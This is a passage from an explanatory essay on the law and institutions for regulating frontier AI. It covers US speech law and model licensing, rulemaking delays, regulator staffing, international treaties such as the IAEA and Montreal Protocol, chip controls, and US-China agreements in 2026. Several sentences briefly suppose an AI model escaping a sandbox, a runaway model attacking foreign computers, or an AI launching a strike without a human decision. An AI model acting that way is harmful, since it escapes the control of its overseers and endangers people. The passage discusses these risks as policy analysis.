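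The government has met this standard once in a case about nuclear secrets. In 1979 the magazine The Progressive planned to publish an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Act treats such information as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. A judge blocked publication, but a newspaper printed similar material and the government dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on the judge's order.

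Mark and Scher doubt that a court would extend this to AI research without hard evidence of danger. Physicists could cite actual explosions, but as of September 2025 there had been no comparable AI disaster. The hacks of 2026 are evidence that models can do real damage outside a laboratory, though they were far less destructive than a hydrogen bomb. A law that classified all research on more capable models would probably fail, but one that covered a specific method for getting a model to design a pathogen would have a better chance.

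Approval of models is easier to defend, partly because model weights may not count as speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. The courts treated his source code as speech because people can read and discuss it. The appeals court did not extend this to object code, the version that only a machine reads. Mark and Scher think weights are more like object code, since people don't discuss the billions of individual parameters, while the algorithms used to train a model are more like source code. The Supreme Court has never settled the question.

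If releasing a model counts as speech, a licensing system would be an administrative prior restraint. Courts have allowed such systems if they have clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge, and if the government has to justify a refusal. That last condition is hard to reconcile with the main point of approval regulation, which is that the developer must show its product is safe. Congress could address this by requiring the developer to produce evidence of safety and the regulator to explain in court why that evidence was inadequate.

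If a rule restricts speech because of its content, the government must prove that the rule serves a compelling interest and restricts little else. The government can avoid these conditions if a court finds that the rule is "content-neutral", meaning that it does not depend on what the speech is about. A rule that every large model must pass a test of whether it can escape from a sandbox might qualify. A rule that a model must not explain how to make anthrax would not, because it clearly concerns content.

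The best precedent here is a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving "material support" to terrorist groups, even against an organisation that wanted to teach two of them peaceful ways to settle conflicts. The government did not have to show that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher infer that a court would probably accept limits on models that help people make biological weapons, but might find the risk of losing control of an AI system too abstract. A legislature worried about both risks should probably address them in separate provisions, so that one can remain in force if a court strikes down the other.

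### The time it takes to write a rule

American agencies need clear authority from Congress. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency must point to "clear congressional authorization" before it decides a question of great economic or political importance. In 2024 the Court ruled that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency could license AI models in general. They also doubt that a president could rely on the Defense Production Act, which is meant to secure supplies for national defence and contains little about keeping a product off the market.

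Once an agency has authority, it still has to write the rules. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a major proposal. The public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, or as long as 180 for a complex rule, and the agency must respond to the comments. The White House may take another 90 days to review the final version. Together these steps can take from 210 to 360 days, not counting the time to draft the rule.

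A separate law, the Paperwork Reduction Act, requires an agency to get approval before asking ten or more people or companies the same questions. Mark and Scher say this can take 208 days, but their total leaves out a final 60-day review that brings the steps they list to 268 days. An agency could avoid the delay by questioning fewer than ten developers individually, but not if the questions are part of a general rule.

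Leading developers release new models several times a year, so a rule could be out of date before it took effect. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from much of the usual rulemaking procedure. Agencies can already skip public comment for "good cause", and a 2012 government survey found that they had issued about a third of rules without advance notice. But relying on this exception is risky. A court struck down the federal mask mandate for transport during the Covid-19 pandemic partly because officials had used the exception improperly.

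A full exemption would go too far, because comments from outside experts are one of the few ways a new regulator can learn that it has misunderstood something. Congress could instead let the agency put an urgent rule into force at once and collect comments afterwards, with a deadline for revising it. The agency would still need evidence for its decisions, since courts can overturn a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious".

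### Hiring the experts

Each of these sanctions depends on someone noticing a breach and understanding it. The EU's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when its new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The NRC had roughly 2,800 staff in 2024 to supervise US nuclear reactors and users of radioactive materials.

A shortage of expertise also affects how a regulator should write its requirements. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares broad principles, such as that AI systems should be "safe and secure", with specific rules, such as a set procedure for testing a model. Rules are clearer and easier to enforce, but they go out of date and can encourage developers to follow their wording rather than their purpose. Because researchers understand the risks poorly, the paper recommends that regulators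 start mostly with principles, closely supervise how developers apply them, and add more rules over time.

Regulation by broad principles rests on the assumption that regulators can judge a developer's precautions better than they can prescribe them. This seems right, since a good reviewer can find flaws in a safety case that she could not have written herself. But principles are harder to enforce than specific rules, so this approach needs the most expertise when the regulator has the least. Schuett and colleagues therefore call for governments to build up their capacity urgently. In the United States, a court that treated a model's release as speech would also want clear standards, and "safe and secure" is not a clear standard. Congress could put the principle in the law and have the regulator publish specific tests and update them often.

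Governments can hire good people if they try. Britain's AI Security Institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety research at Google DeepMind, and built a large technical staff by paying more than most government jobs. The institute tests models but can't punish anyone, so it hasn't had to persuade its researchers to spend years on legal cases.

A regulator could pay for specialist staff with a small levy on developers. A levy of 0.1 per cent on a developer with a turnover of $60 billion would raise $60 million a year, enough for 150 specialists at $400,000 each. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. The levy should be compulsory and fixed by law, so that a developer can't threaten to withhold it.

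The EU could assign three or four of its 36 evaluators to each of ten leading developers. The NRC has only two resident inspectors per plant, but they can consult nearly 3,000 colleagues and decades of accident records when they find something they don't understand.

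## Enforcing the same rules across borders

A regulator normally has authority only within its own country. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor in Ohio but not one in Ontario. Yet a virus that escapes from a laboratory can spread to other countries and kill people who had no say in the laboratory's rules.

Governments also have a reason to make their rules too weak. In the earlier worked example, with $100 billion of benefits and $100 trillion of possible damage, release was worthwhile only if the chance of danger was below about 1 in 1,000. Suppose the developer's home country would get all the benefits but suffer only 5 per cent of the damage, or $5 trillion. A government that counted only its own gains and losses would approve the release if the chance of danger was below 0.1 / 5.1, or about 1 in 50. This limit is about twenty times higher than the one that makes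 sense for the world as a whole.

### Moving the work abroad

Strict rules can also drive developers to countries with laxer ones. Wilson gives the example of Richard Seed, an American physicist who wanted to be the first person to clone a human and threatened to do it in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned cloning. Such threats are easy to make, and Seed never cloned anyone. But a few scientists have moved. Roger Pedersen, a stem-cell biologist, left California for Cambridge in 2001, partly because he doubted that the American government would fund research on human embryonic cells. Most of his American colleagues stayed, though, and in 2004 Californian voters approved $3 billion of state money for such research.

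A large market can limit developers' incentive to move to countries with weaker rules. The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model, so a developer that left Paris for Singapore would escape the Act only by giving up its European customers. The risk of losing customers has no effect on a military laboratory or a university virologist, because neither sells a product.

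A regulator that controls a scarce input can reach some developers that it cannot reach through market access. American public money helped to pay for Ron Fouchier's bird flu experiments in the Netherlands, so American officials could set conditions for a Dutch laboratory. For AI, the scarce input is advanced chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies capable of carrying them out. By comparison, each dual-use good that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

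In November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy because it was trying to develop its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was "probably many years behind". If he is right, the United States will keep this leverage for some time, but each new restriction gives China another reason to develop its own chips.

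### Wilson's treaty

Wilson concluded in 2013 that only a global treaty would be adequate. He wanted one treaty to cover bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI because he expected these fields to merge, for example in a tiny particle that releases an engineered microbe when it detects certain genes. He also considered amending existing treaties, but none had been written with such catastrophes in mind.

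The body of experts described earlier would look for "reasonable grounds for concern" about a technology. If it found any, every member country would have to regulate or suspend the work until its supporters had answered the concern. For example, a laboratory that wanted to make a flu virus more contagious might have to show that its containment would hold.

The body would include scientists, lawyers, government officials and representatives of civil society from all regions of the world. Wilson thought the public should help decide how much risk was acceptable, so the experts would have to invite comments before any major decision that was not urgent.

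He modelled the body's powers on those of the US Environmental Protection Agency. The body could require permits, reports and impact statements, set safety rules for laboratories, and restrict products or ban a technology. It could also punish violators who had not yet harmed anyone. The most dangerous laboratories would have to register internationally, give notice of regulated work and open their records to inspectors. Countries would have to keep the number of such laboratories low enough for officials to supervise.

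Wilson would also make governments pay for serious damage caused by their failure to regulate a laboratory. In principle this corrects the incentive to set lax rules, because the home country would bear the whole $100 trillion loss instead of $5 trillion. But no government could pay that much, so countries can be judgment-proof too.

Member countries could overrule the experts, but only by a majority or two-thirds vote (Wilson doesn't specify which). If the treaty had 190 members, that would take 96 or 127 votes. The experts could also propose changes to the treaty, such as adding a new technology, and the same kind of vote would make a change binding on all members.

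This arrangement protects the experts from a single powerful country, but it may also keep powerful countries out. If every member has one vote, countries without AI companies could outvote the United States and China on AI. Either could refuse to join, and the treaty would then not bind the developers that matter most.

Wilson also proposes "science courts". Before admitting expert evidence, American judges consider whether it can be tested and whether scientists generally accept it. Wilson objects that nobody can safely test a claim about a global catastrophe, and that scientists seldom agree that an unlikely one will happen. He suggests that each country set up a special court, or that the treaty create an international one where citizens could bring cases themselves. The judges would be lawyers who understood science, and they would have to consider minority scientific opinions, even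 untestable ones. For some activities, the developer would have to prove that the risk was acceptable.

Such a court could have heard the case against the Large Hadron Collider, which American judges dismissed without examining the physics. It would also attract people with baseless fears, so it would need a quick way to reject claims that lack a plausible mechanism. An international court would also need national police to enforce its injunctions.

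### Three existing regimes

Wilson took his voting rule from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which countries phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The table compares the protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Biological Weapons Convention.

| Regime | What outsiders can check | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Declared nuclear material and sites, with measurements, cameras, seals and visits; in many countries, undeclared sites too | The agency's board reports the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions |
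| Biological Weapons Convention | Nothing by right; countries exchange annual reports that nobody verifies | Another country can complain to the Security Council |
| Montreal Protocol | Each country's figures for production and trade; scientists can also measure the chemicals in the air | Advice and financial help, then warnings, then loss of trading rights |

A country declares to the IAEA how much uranium and plutonium it has, inspectors measure the material, and the country must explain any difference. This system failed in Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War because the government did some of its weapons work in undeclared buildings at a site the inspectors regularly visited. In 1997 the agency therefore introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access at short notice, though countries can decline to sign it.

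Better inspection does not guarantee that anyone will stop a breach. In 1992 inspectors' measurements contradicted North Korea's account of its plutonium, and the IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council the next year. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Hughes blames such failures on the UN's inability to apply enough economic and military pressure, and counts Iraq before the 2003 invasion among them. Iraq is a poor example, because the IAEA had correctly reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme there.

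Countries cannot settle even basic factual disputes through the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of supporting biological weapons work in Ukraine and asked the Security Council for an investigation. Russia and China voted in favor; the United States, Britain and France voted against; and the other ten members abstained. Outsiders learned little about the laboratories from the vote, though it did show how some countries were aligned.

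Diplomats spent years negotiating an inspection agreement for the convention before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials worried that inspections would expose companies' secrets and secret biodefence research. Hughes adds that developing countries slowed the talks by insisting on help to obtain biotechnology for peaceful purposes. He cites American industry experts' plans for inspections that would protect trade secrets, but expects that cheats could deceive any system.

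The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors either, yet it has worked much better. A few companies made most of the chemicals it controls, and they soon had substitutes to sell. Members may not trade these chemicals with non-members, which made it expensive to stay out, and a fund helps poorer countries pay for the change. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. They had found the rise by measuring the air, after national reports had missed it. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell.

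The Montreal Protocol's voting rule is narrower than Wilson's. Two-thirds of the members present can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, and the decision binds those who voted against it. The two-thirds must include majorities of both the developed and the developing countries. But adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Wilson would let a vote bring a new field of research under his treaty for all members. Copying the Montreal rule more closely would make his treaty slower to adapt, but more countries might join.

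### Which features suit AI

In spring 2023 three of OpenAI's founders proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", and the UN secretary-general soon supported the idea. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expected several institutions with overlapping work rather than a single agency. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, has since described in more detail how an IAEA-style agency might operate.

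Belfield's agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. The IAEA similarly promotes nuclear power and guards against its misuse. Shared benefits would give countries without leading developers a reason to join, but promoting a technology can conflict with policing it. The United States split its Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s partly because the same officials were both promoting and regulating reactors.

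Inspectors could begin by checking data centres remotely. They would send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that did not respond in time might be busy with an unreported training run. The inspectors would not learn what the chip was computing, so companies could keep their methods secret. Later, inspectors might visit to check the chips for tampering.

Belfield proposes enforcing the standards through a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries could import advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified their regulation. He compares this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it also resembles the Montreal Protocol's limits on trade with non-members. The agreement's main advantage is that exporters could act without the Security Council, where the United States and China can veto any penalty. However, it would give no leverage over a country that makes its own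 chips.

Belfield answers three common objections to comparing AI with nuclear technology. Critics say countries disagree about how dangerous AI is, and he replies that tests of new models will provide evidence. They say software, unlike uranium, is intangible, and he points to the physical scale of training. He projected that a single training run could use 5 gigawatts of electricity by 2030, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce. They also say the IAEA has failed, but he thinks most assessments judge it a success.

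His reply about software is right about training a model but not about a finished model, which somebody can copy to another country in minutes. He accepts that his case would be much weaker if companies learned to spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power needed.

Another weakness of the nuclear comparison is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept inspections, so the IAEA mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, and an AI agency that exempted those two countries from inspection would miss most of the danger.

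Rivals sometimes accept limited inspection. Hughes notes that the United States and Russia refused "anytime, anywhere" visits in the arms treaties of the 1990s. But they let each other's inspectors count the warheads on missiles at declared bases. An agreement on AI could start the same way, with inspectors counting chips at declared data centres.

### Supranational force or competing states

Hughes wants much stronger institutions, with agencies monitoring laboratories in every country and penalties for breaches ranging from economic sanctions to military force. He quotes Albert Einstein, who told the United Nations in 1947 that peace required a "supranational authority". He complains that most countries do not bring their laws into line even with agreements they have already made.

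In *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (2018), Craig Lerner, a law professor at George Mason University, doubts that a global authority is feasible, because the countries with the most to gain from a technology will not give up control of it. He also thinks such an authority would be bad at its job, because people in one institution tend to think alike. He recalls that few experts in the early 1980s foresaw the collapse of the Soviet Union. Separate countries, he argues, can try different policies and learn from the results, and their voters can remove leaders who fail.

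Lerner calculates that if ten independent teams each have a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. He thinks this is considerably better than the odds if all the teams' members worked together.

The same calculation counts against Lerner when the aim is to prevent an accident. If ten countries each have a 10 per cent chance of letting a pandemic virus escape, the chance that at least one does is also 65 per cent, and one escape is enough to cause a pandemic. His argument is therefore a good reason to keep many research teams, since only one has to find a cure, but it is not a good reason to let each country choose its own safety rules.

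Lerner's historical evidence is also mixed. He attributes the Manhattan Project's speed to clear national control, but the project created a catastrophic technology, and British scientists contributed to it. With American and Soviet support, the World Health Organization's campaign eradicated smallpox by 1980. Lerner also thought that small groups could do dangerous AI research cheaply and unnoticed, but they can no longer train the most capable models that way.

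Lerner is more persuasive about the danger of the authority itself. Its staff might feel that a mission to save humanity entitled them to override dissenters, and modern technology could help them do so. He warns against overstating this risk, but he would count a tyrannical global institution among the possible catastrophes. Hughes does not explain who would restrain an agency that could use military force. No one is likely to use force against the United States or China, because both have nuclear weapons. The world would then accept the danger of such an agency without gaining control over the leading developers.

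A less dangerous design would divide the powers. International inspectors could visit sites and publish what they found, national regulators could punish developers, and other countries could stop supplying chips or laboratory equipment to a country whose regulator did nothing. Like Hughes's plan, this would still fail against a self-sufficient country determined to cheat.

### A duty that may already exist

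Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges countries to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction, so a new treaty may not be needed to create this obligation. They derive a duty to regulate from the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law, and from human rights law, which requires governments to protect life. Scientists disagree about the size of the risk but generally accept that it is not zero.

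The argument's appeals to precaution and to the right to life are both open to challenge. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel declined to decide whether precaution was a general principle of international law, and governments still disagree about it. China has signed but never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main global treaty on the right to life. Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider relied on the right to life when they asked the European Court of Human Rights for an emergency order, and the court refused.

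Climate law offers a more encouraging precedent. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court relied partly on the right to life when it ordered the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25 per cent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. But that court could derive a figure from scientific reports and international targets. A judge who accepted Druzin and colleagues' argument would have no comparable target for AI, and a government could claim that even a weak law fulfilled its duty. The argument seems most useful to citizens and diplomats pressing a government that has done nothing.

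### The American and Chinese agreements of 2026

In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November. The two sides planned to share methods for testing advanced models and to alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

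A direct channel between the two governments could help if, for example, a runaway model in one country attacked computers in the other and the attack looked like a military operation. Nuclear history offers a precedent. In 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident until a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Within five months of the accident, countries adopted a convention that requires them to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. The AI channel will need a similar definition of what each side must report, or either government could keep quiet about an embarrassing incident.

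The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, but he also described the limit as applying to "major military actions". On the narrower reading, an AI system might still launch a small strike by itself. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Compliance would be difficult to check because an inspector examining a missile launcher could not easily tell whether an officer or a computer would make the final decision.

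These agreements do not require either country to regulate its developers. At the time of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for cooperation on safety, while Trump rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
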